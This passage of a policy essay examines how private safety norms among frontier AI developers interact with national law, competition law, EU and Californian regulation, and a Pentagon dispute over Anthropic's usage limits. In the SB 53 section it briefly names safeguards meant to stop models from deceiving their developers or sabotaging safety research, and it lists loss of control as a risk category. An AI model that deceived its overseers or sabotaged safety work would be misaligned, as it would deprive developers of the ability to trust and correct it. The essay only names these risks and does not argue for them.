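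Demands for user data come closest to creating an actual conflict today. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, in *AI regulation* (2025), recount how an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in Europe. Congress responded in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. EU data protection law, however, allows such a transfer only if an international agreement supports the order or the company has another legal ground. A developer served with a warrant for a German user's conversations may find such a ground, and an American court may weigh the foreign law before enforcing the warrant. If neither happens, the developer cannot obey both laws. Developers could make such conflicts rarer by agreeing to delete conversations quickly or to encrypt them so that only the user can read them.

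National laws can also conflict over deleting data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York, handling copyright claims by news publishers, ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. EU law gives people a right to have personal data erased, with an exception for data needed in legal claims. OpenAI could obey both the order and EU law if that exception covers millions of conversations unrelated to the case, which is debatable. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

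Conflicts between national rules on content are usually the easiest to avoid, even though they look the sharpest. China requires public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", while a US executive order of July 2025 directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. One model could hardly give an answer about Taiwan that satisfied both. But the Chinese rule covers services to the public in mainland China and the American order covers purchases by federal agencies, so a company could offer two versions. A shared norm that required every developer to give the same answers everywhere would make the conflict harder to avoid.

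None of these examples concerns the core of the safety frameworks. No major government forbids developers to protect their model weights or to test whether their models could help someone make biological weapons, so developers can adopt strict common rules on both. National laws are more likely to conflict over who may see the test results.

### Following the strictest large market

Developers can also adopt the same practices without agreeing to do so. If one large market has a strict rule, each company may decide separately to follow it worldwide. Scholars call this the Brussels effect because the EU has produced many examples. Lancieri and colleagues cite Apple, which switched iPhones worldwide to USB-C ports, starting with the iPhone 15, after the EU required them.

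Let R be the profit a developer earns in Europe before the rule, c the cost of obeying the rule there, L the profit it would lose elsewhere by applying it worldwide, and V the cost of maintaining a separate version for Europe. A single strict version costs c + L, two versions cost c + V, and leaving Europe costs R. The developer adopts the strict version worldwide only if L is less than V and c + L is less than R.

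Suppose a developer would lose $500 million by leaving the European market, complying with a European rule costs $100 million, and applying that rule outside Europe costs another $50 million. If the rule affects training, a separate European version might mean training a second model for $300 million. One strict model then costs the developer $150 million, compared with $400 million for two models and $500 million for leaving, so the developer applies the European rule everywhere. If the rule only requires a longer report, a separate European version might add just $10 million to the cost of complying, and the developer will publish the report only in Europe. If the cost of complying rises to $600 million, leaving is the cheapest option.

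These numbers are invented, but all three results have happened in some form. Schwab and colleagues report the argument that EU privacy law spread because firms had to rebuild their data systems and then had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. AI documents are much easier to vary between regions, but safeguards built into frontier models could still spread if the EU specifies its requirements early enough. Lancieri and colleagues note that Apple and Meta have both withheld AI models from Europe and blamed its regulation.

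Other governments must also tolerate the strict rule. In August 2025 the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, warned technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans to comply with foreign rules. A company can meet that objection by applying European content rules only in Europe, but it then gives up the single worldwide version. Lancieri and colleagues expect such resistance to prevent a Brussels effect for AI in general, because governments see it as a matter of sovereignty and national security.

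Where the Brussels effect works, it has two advantages over a private norm. A regulator can fine a company that breaks the rule, and the rule applies to every developer that sells in the market, including those that would never sign a pledge. But it depends on a government willing to legislate and enforce. Schwab and colleagues quote the analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks the EU's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. A private norm can also cover matters that the strict market's laws don't address, such as models that a company uses only internally.

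Regulation and private norms can help each other. Developers lose little by promising to run a test everywhere if a European rule already forces most of them to run it. A European regulator can also require a test that developers already run by custom without driving any of them away, because complying would change little for them.

### Moving the work somewhere else

A company that dislikes a strict rule may comply, leave, or engage in regulatory arbitrage, which means moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules while still selling to customers in the strict one. Lancieri and colleagues explain that arbitrage is hard for a car maker, because officials can stop cars at the border, and much easier for a digital service that has nothing to seize.

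Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States, where it successfully defended the copying as fair use. Europeans could use the service, although the copying might have broken European copyright law if it had taken place in Europe. An AI model can likewise be trained in one country and used in another. The EU AI Act requires developers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether EU copyright law covers training abroad, which gives developers a reason to train outside the EU.

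Governments can respond by extending their laws to activities abroad, as the EU did when it based the AI Act on where a model is sold. But each extension makes overlaps with other countries' laws more likely, so closing a gap can create a conflict. Companies can also reward a government for staying lenient. According to Lancieri and colleagues, Ireland attracted technology firms with low taxes and light regulation, gained jobs and exports, and left other EU countries with some of the costs.

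A private norm could keep companies that follow it from reducing their safety work by moving to a more permissive country. If developers promised to run the same tests wherever they trained their models, building a cluster in such a country would lower their electricity costs or taxes but not reduce their safety work. But a developer that broke the promise would gain an advantage over those that kept it, and the permissive country would have no reason to stop it.

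In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues predicted that AI rules would stay fragmented, with occasional cooperation among countries that share interests, perhaps the United States and Europe against China. They allow that a consensus on catastrophic danger could change this. If they are right, private norms will be most useful inside such a bloc, where most laws differ only in the minimum standards they set. Across blocs, governments will more often forbid the disclosures that developers need to check one another's compliance.

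## Does competition law let rival developers agree on safety rules?

A promise among rival developers to follow the same safety rule is an agreement among competitors, which competition law (antitrust law in the United States) restricts in every large market. It generally allows developers to share warnings and write common tests, but an agreement to slow down together would probably be illegal in the United States and hard to defend in the European Union.

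A global norm has to satisfy the competition law of each country whose market it affects, even if developers sign their agreement elsewhere. In *Hartford Fire*, London reinsurers faced American antitrust claims because their conduct affected the American market.

### When a shared norm becomes an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A plaintiff can prove an agreement without a signed contract, using statements and conduct that show a shared commitment. Separate decisions are lawful under Section 1, even if one company knowingly copies another. Anthropic could delay its next model, and OpenAI could match Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators, as long as each company decided for itself.

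Competition law makes it harder for safety practices to become custom. A practice becomes custom only if companies accept it as an obligation, but a developer that says it owes compliance to its rivals gives a plaintiff evidence of an agreement. If it insists that it acts alone, it lowers its legal risk but gives its rivals less reason to expect it to hold back when they do.

American courts condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, without examining their effects. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that bare agreements to restrict output also belong to this "per se" category. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which requires the plaintiff to first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then point to a competitive benefit, such as a better product, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved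 it.

### Engineers, boilers and plastic pipes

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), the society's code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this defence. Under the rule of reason, a court asks whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and only Congress can decide that competition itself is too dangerous. Developers can therefore argue that a common test helps customers compare models, but not that a race between them is bad for the public.

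Companies can also use safety standards to harm a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v Hydrolevel* (1982), a small company had developed a new device to cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the dominant manufacturer sat on the committee that interpreted the society's boiler code. He helped draft a question to the society about such devices, and the committee's chairman prepared an answer implying that the newcomer's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the answer to discourage customers from buying it. The Supreme Court held the society itself liable, although it had gained nothing, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The planned Standards Authority could face the same liability if a member's engineer used an official ruling to discredit a competitor's model.

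In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic tubes for protecting electrical wiring in its model code, which many governments adopted as law. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court let a verdict against one of the producers stand. It accepted that private standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgement and the procedure keeps people with an economic interest from controlling the result.

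### European and Chinese law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, and it lists limits on technical development as an example. Such an agreement is still lawful if the developers can prove that it improves products or promotes progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves real competition in the market.

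Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a standard normally doesn't harm competition if any competitor may help write it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair terms. A binding safety norm doesn't meet the third condition. That doesn't make it illegal, but the companies can't rely on these conditions and have to examine the norm's effects on competition.

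In 1999 the European Commission accepted a restriction of this kind when it approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit. In 2021, however, it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. AI developers would argue that their agreement makes products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement held back cleaner ones. But the case confirms that an agreement on technical development can be a cartel even if the companies never discuss prices.

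China's Anti-Monopoly Law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or the development of new technology. It exempts agreements for certain purposes, such as unifying product standards, if the companies show that competition will not suffer severely and consumers will benefit. It also applies to agreements made abroad that restrict competition in China.

### Which safety norms carry the most risk?

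No court has yet ruled on any of these norms for AI, so the ranking below is a judgement. It is based on the cases above and on Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which places technical warnings well within the law and coordination on release dates or the pace of innovation much closer to being illegal.

| Norm | Legal risk | Main concern | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
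| Sharing threat information | Low | Warnings could reveal business plans | Share technical details only |
| Common test methods | Low to moderate | The authors could design tests that favour their own models | Open membership, published reasons and appeals |
| Common release thresholds | Moderate to high | Rivals jointly decide which products reach customers | Strong evidence for the threshold, with each company making its own release decision |
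| Excluding non-members | High if members control something that competitors need | A newcomer cannot compete | Objective conditions that any developer can meet |
| Agreed slowdown | Very high | Rivals restrict output and innovation directly | A legal requirement or a statutory exemption |

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce American antitrust law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyberattacks were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A developer could follow the same approach to warn others about a new way to defeat a model's safeguards.

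Shared safety thresholds are harder to defend under competition law. The antitrust risk of the Seoul commitments is low because each signatory set its own threshold. If the signatories all promised not to release a model that scored above 60 percent on a test of hacking ability, they would be deciding together which models customers could buy. They could argue that buyers value safe models, but plaintiffs would ask why each company couldn't set that threshold alone.

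Safety arrangements that exclude competitors already raise antitrust questions. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave its members exclusive access to Mythos Preview, a model that finds security flaws. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* cites an analysis suggesting that this exclusivity could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from the public is easier to justify than keeping it from a competent competitor that could also use it to protect its customers.

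### The calls to pace development

The 2026 proposals fall in the bottom row of the table. In July, leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed a way to relieve that pressure. He asked developers to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outsiders confirm it, but he did not ask them to stop training.

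The legal risk differs between his three steps. In the first, each company admits permanent evaluators, which it can do without an agreement with a rival. But an evaluator who worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI would learn both companies' training plans, and passing them on could be an unlawful exchange of information.

The second step combines common safety standards with "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress" in democratic countries. Standards can be lawful if the procedure for setting them is fair. Holland & Knight consider limits on progress in the form of agreements on how much computing power to use, how to structure training runs, and how far to let AI improve its successors. They contrast a promise to slow down collectively with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally but does not guarantee more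 time.

Developers could argue that a speed limit is a necessary part of a wider safety project, which might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. They would then have to explain how the limit benefits competition. The obvious answer is that racing is dangerous, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the engineers.

The third step is cooperation between democratic and authoritarian governments. Antitrust law applies to agreements among companies, not treaties among states, so antitrust becomes an issue again only if companies settle the terms themselves.

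Four subscribers to AI services have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. Their proposed class action of 18 September claims that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, reducing what customers get for their money. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. They rely almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as the offer and other executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite his request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that he knew the risk. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, they argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows *Professional Engineers*.

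The weakness of the case is that Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with an essay, but their replies set no speed limit. The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an actual commitment to act and that it made their subscriptions worse.

### Do the companies need a waiver?

Amodei and OpenAI gave different answers, partly because they were talking about different things. Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then disclosed that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.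 Lehane is probably right that developers can exchange warnings without a waiver, but Amodei is right that limits on the pace of development need more legal protection.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption and compared them to "moat digging", an attempt to keep challengers out. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said the administration was considering updating its guidance on cybersecurity cooperation to cover AI and was following the matter "very closely", according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He offered to meet any frontier developer but said none had asked for a meeting. He did not announce an investigation of the developers.

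The companies' position may have changed since. Law360's October article *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

### The arguments over an exemption

Supporters of an exemption can point out that official guidance binds only the agencies that issue it. The guidance may persuade a judge, but customers can still sue and, if they win, recover three times their loss. If a jury found that an agreement had reduced the value of ten million subscriptions by $2 a month each for a year, the loss would be $240 million and the damages $720 million, all of which the plaintiffs could collect from one defendant. Because of that risk, a cautious lawyer might advise against even a lawful meeting.

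Existing statutes help only in part. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and limits damages to actual losses if the participants notify the government. But it doesn't cover most agreements that restrict a member's other research, so it is poorly suited to an agreement to slow development. Companies also lack general guidance, because the antitrust agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation among competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central, had not replaced them by July 2026.

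Congress has made exceptions to antitrust law before. The Defense Production Act of 1950 gave companies a defense against antitrust claims over voluntary agreements that the government sponsored and monitored, if the attorney general found that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. Federal officials used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. A similar law for AI could let developers discuss limits with officials present.

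Opponents of an exemption reply that useful cooperation is already legal. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says the law does not prohibit "legitimate collaboration in the context of safety and security". Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* also finds more room for joint work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) suggests a motive, since a company that already bears the cost of strict safeguards gains an advantage once the state imposes the same cost on its competitors.

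Developers who ask for an antitrust exemption may be sincere, and the danger may be real, but Congress would still have to judge the exemption by its terms. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract data. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, a person familiar with the proposal told Bloomberg that lawmakers had added it to the annual defence bill. It would mainly protect the norms that already carry the least antitrust risk, and would not authorise an agreement to slow AI development.

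Even a broad exemption would not require any developer to join an agreement or comply with it. It would also change only American law, so the European Commission could still fine participants up to 10 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Legislation that sets the pace directly would avoid much of this problem, because each developer would be obeying the law instead of an agreement with its rivals. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that includes speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Developers may lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors do not violate the Sherman Act by jointly petitioning the government, even if they hope to harm a rival. The steel producers in *Allied Tube* could not use that defence because they had packed the meeting of a private association.

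## How do governments adopt, delegate to or override private norms?

Governments have mostly adopted frontier developers' safety norms by requiring each company to follow a framework it writes itself. The company usually decides much of the framework's content, and the state penalizes violations. Some governments now want to license private bodies to check the results. Less often, a government tries to override a norm, as the US Department of Defense did when Anthropic limited military use of its models.

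### How Europe turned frameworks into evidence

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" but does not specify how. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to fill that gap after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. The European Commission published it in July 2025. According to the Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter covers only these models. The other two chapters, on transparency and copyright, cover the duties of all providers of general-purpose models.

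The safety chapter builds on the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul. A signatory takes the following steps:

1. It writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which levels it will accept. The framework must cover at least chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.
2. It tests each model, usually with the help of independent outside evaluators, and compares the results with those levels.
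3. It adds safeguards, and does not release the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.
4. It sends the framework and a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
5. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

The company still sets its own thresholds, as it did under the Seoul commitments, but it now has to justify them to an official.

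Providers that decline to sign the code still have the duties behind it and must "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but no Chinese developer. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

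Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Meta, which refused to sign the code, is subject to the same powers as the signatories. It can choose another method of managing the risk, but it has to persuade the AI Office that this method works, without a code that both sides already accept.

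### California makes the promise binding

California's SB 53 gives companies more freedom over the content of their frameworks than the EU code does. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, but the law does not set a minimum level of safety. The developer must then follow its published framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Whistleblowers can sue if their employer retaliates against them.

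SB 53 closes part of the gap left by the law on deception, because it is enough to show that the company did not follow its framework.

A developer can still change the framework. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A Californian developer keeps control of its rule after the state adopts it, unlike the merchants whose customs Lord Mansfield turned into law.

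### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a developer had breached SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI placed in its "High" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for such models to stop them from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

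OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In the safety report it published with the model, OpenAI had explained that the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability, but admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

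The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear rule before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, did not think the rule was ambiguous.

OpenAI may have a reasonable defence, but its clarification came at an awkward time. A framework hardly restrains a release if the developer can settle the framework's meaning in the document announcing that release. A court would not have to accept the company's reading. Nolan reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attorney general later sued OpenAI, mainly over the attack on Hugging Face.

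That attack exposed a different weakness in SB 53, which did not require anyone to disclose the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI then asked California to extend the law to models still in training.

### Audits in New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act requires similar safety disclosures and incident reports, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of whether developers comply with their safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

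An audit might have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex sooner, because an auditor could have asked OpenAI before the release which safeguards it considered necessary. But a compliance audit cannot fix a weak framework, because the auditor has no breach to report if a company promises very little and keeps its promise.

Anthropic and OpenAI helped to shape the laws in both states before they passed. Chris Lehane of OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that similar state laws can create a national standard before Congress acts. Rebecca Kern, a journalist who covers Congress, told Broadband Breakfast that a federal law based on these state laws would meet less resistance because the companies had already influenced the requirements. For the same reason, such laws are more likely to confirm what the leading developers already do than to require something they have refused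 to do.

### Why formal standards come late

Governments can also delegate the writing of rules. In the EU this usually leads to a harmonised standard. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one, and their technical committees, which include many company experts, draft it by consensus. National standards bodies then vote on the draft. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that meet the standard are then presumed to comply with the law, which is stronger protection than the code of practice gives them.

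A privately written standard can become part of public law. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a case about crushed stone that had damaged buildings in Ireland, the European Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law and that the court can interpret it.

Standards can also spread rules across borders. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires member states to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards where suitable. But the agreement covers goods, and most customers use frontier models as online services.

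Huw Roberts and Marta Ziosi, who study AI standards, argue that formal standards bodies suit issues that experts have largely settled. Consensus takes years, and the committees need established methods to write down. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI systems by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for those systems.

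Some parts of AI safety are ready for formal standardisation. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and review its own performance. It does not define when a model becomes too dangerous to release. A committee that tried to define this today would be choosing between the incompatible thresholds in the companies' frameworks, and the tests for the threshold it chose could be out of date before the final vote.

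### Licensing private regulators

Two proposals try to combine the speed of private standard-setting with public control. The first, Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would have a government authorise several private bodies, each with its own technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of these bodies. If the body confirmed that the developer met a heightened standard of care, the developer would be protected from tort claims, such as negligence claims, over its customers' misuse of its models.

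Ball wants these bodies to oversee a whole company, including its internal models and research practices, because developers change individual models almost weekly. He also expects them to pass safety information between rivals that might otherwise worry about antitrust law.

The main objection is that victims bear the losses so that developers have an incentive to get certified. In the earlier example, the hospital could not recover its losses from a certified developer, even if a court would otherwise have found the developer careless. Ball would answer that society gets better precautions in return. Those precautions depend on strict certifiers, and developers have a reason to choose the most lenient one. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this race to the bottom, but they depend on the government noticing it and acting.

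Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets, which, unlike Ball's plan, would not let companies opt out. The government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm, and licenses private regulators that can show they achieve them. Each AI company must buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators compete by finding cheaper or better methods, and the government can withdraw a licence from one that fails.

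Delegating to private regulators works best when the government can measure the outcome. It could compare two regulators of self-driving cars by counting crashes per million miles. Catastrophes from frontier models are too rare for that, so a lax regulator and a strict one might have the same clean record for years. There are also few frontier developers, so a private regulator might have only one or two clients and could lose half or all of its income by upsetting one.

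### What California kept of the idea

California considered SB 813, a bill close to Ball's plan, and enacted a much weaker version. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill. AI safety groups supported it and technology trade associations opposed it, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

Under an early draft of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

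The final bill, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, drops the presumption. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organisations" that assess the risks of AI systems. The agency must consider existing standards, including those of AI companies, and convene working groups that include engineers from competing developers. A court may treat an audit under one of the standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

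The hospital therefore keeps its full claim. But no developer has to hire a verifier, and the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad report can choose not to request one. Verifiers can charge the companies they assess as long as the payment does not depend on the result. A verifier may still hope that a satisfied client will return.

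From January 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will allow only registered auditors to audit the controls that companies need to comply with California law. Auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and the state can remove them from the registry for misconduct, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). This makes a false audit riskier for the auditor. An audit done only to satisfy the White House Accord might fall outside the law, because state law does not require companies to follow the accord.

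### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require outside verification for the largest companies. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) shows that the bill's duties increase with a developer's size. In the table, the amounts cover the previous 36 months, and each group also has the duties of the groups above it.

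| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, and pass through an independent compliance audit every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Give a licensed verifier continuous access to judge whether safeguards are adequate |

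The bill would correct a weakness of SB 53, which lets a company comply by promising very little. A new under secretary in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for the frameworks. The frameworks would also have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, so a norm that enough developers followed would become a legal expectation for the others. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

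If the verifier found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict the model or suspend its development. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. None of the companies' joint pledges gives an outsider the power to make such a referral.

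The test for adequate safeguards is less reassuring, because safeguards pass if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer estimates the benefits at $50 billion and the verifier estimates a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the model passes, although few people would call that risk acceptable. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who bear the risk.

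The strongest opposition concerns preemption, the power of federal law to displace state law. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up most of what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 require. At a December debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argued for a consistent national standard. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections instead of removing them.

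According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan outlined a revision on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The bill had gone to committee in July, and Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, so a new version is more likely to keep the state laws.

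### The Pentagon and Anthropic's red lines

A government can also try to remove a private norm that limits its own conduct. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms restricted how the military could use its models, and early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use them for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, which barred using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement.

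The department argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own. Both positions have merit. A company has no mandate to set defence policy, but a supplier can normally refuse work, and a customer that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere.

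Besides buying elsewhere, government officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is mainly meant for suppliers through which an adversary could spy on or sabotage military systems, and it put Anthropic's business with other defence contractors at risk.

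Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her because she thought Anthropic was likely to prove that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for speaking publicly about the dispute. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made under a separate statute while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether a developer may permanently impose such limits on a military customer.

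Competition weakened Anthropic's position as much as the law did. OpenAI reached an agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, though it said the agreement protected limits similar to Anthropic's. If every leading developer had insisted on the same terms, the department would have had no immediate substitute, but a joint refusal to supply the department would have raised the same antitrust problems as any boycott.

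The dispute also limits what developers can promise people abroad through private norms. Anthropic's surveillance limit protected Americans, and a developer based in the United States cannot assure a foreign government that the US government will respect a stricter one. The Department of Commerce had even more direct power when it suspended access to two Anthropic models in June, because it could do so without being a customer.

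### Which comes first, the norm or the law?

Private norms for frontier AI have mostly served as a basis for law. Developers created safety frameworks and then promised to publish them, and California and the EU later built legal duties on this practice. Anthropic expected this sequence. In 2024 it argued that some form of outside testing would become a legal requirement, but that industry, government and researchers should first run trials to learn what the tests should measure. By June 2026 its chief executive wanted the tests to be binding, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

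This is a good argument for trying out norms before legislating, because a law that specified the tests of 2023 would now be outdated. But it gives little support for waiting indefinitely, because developers can weaken a norm during the trial, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

The norms also depend on the state, even where companies write most of the content. Before 2026, employees and watchdogs could criticise OpenAI's reading of its framework, but only a public authority can now seek a penalty for it. Private norms replace the law only where legislatures have left a gap, such as on near misses, and a developer can stop following those norms without a legal penalty.

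Legislatures have been quickest to adopt the norms that burden developers least. Publishing a framework and reporting serious incidents are now legal duties in California, but holding back a dangerous model is mostly not a legal duty. A large developer in California could remove a promise to pause from its framework as long as it published the new version and explained why. The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to hold back a dangerous model, because its signatories agree not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable by their own criteria.

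## Are rules made by companies legitimate for everyone they affect?

Rules that AI companies write have a strong claim to legitimacy for the companies that agreed to them and a weaker one for outsiders, who share the risk but had no say. A legislature that turns such a rule into law can add public consent, but only from its own voters. For example, Californians elected the lawmakers who made safety frameworks compulsory, but people in Lagos, who may use the same models, had no vote.

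### Participation, procedure and results

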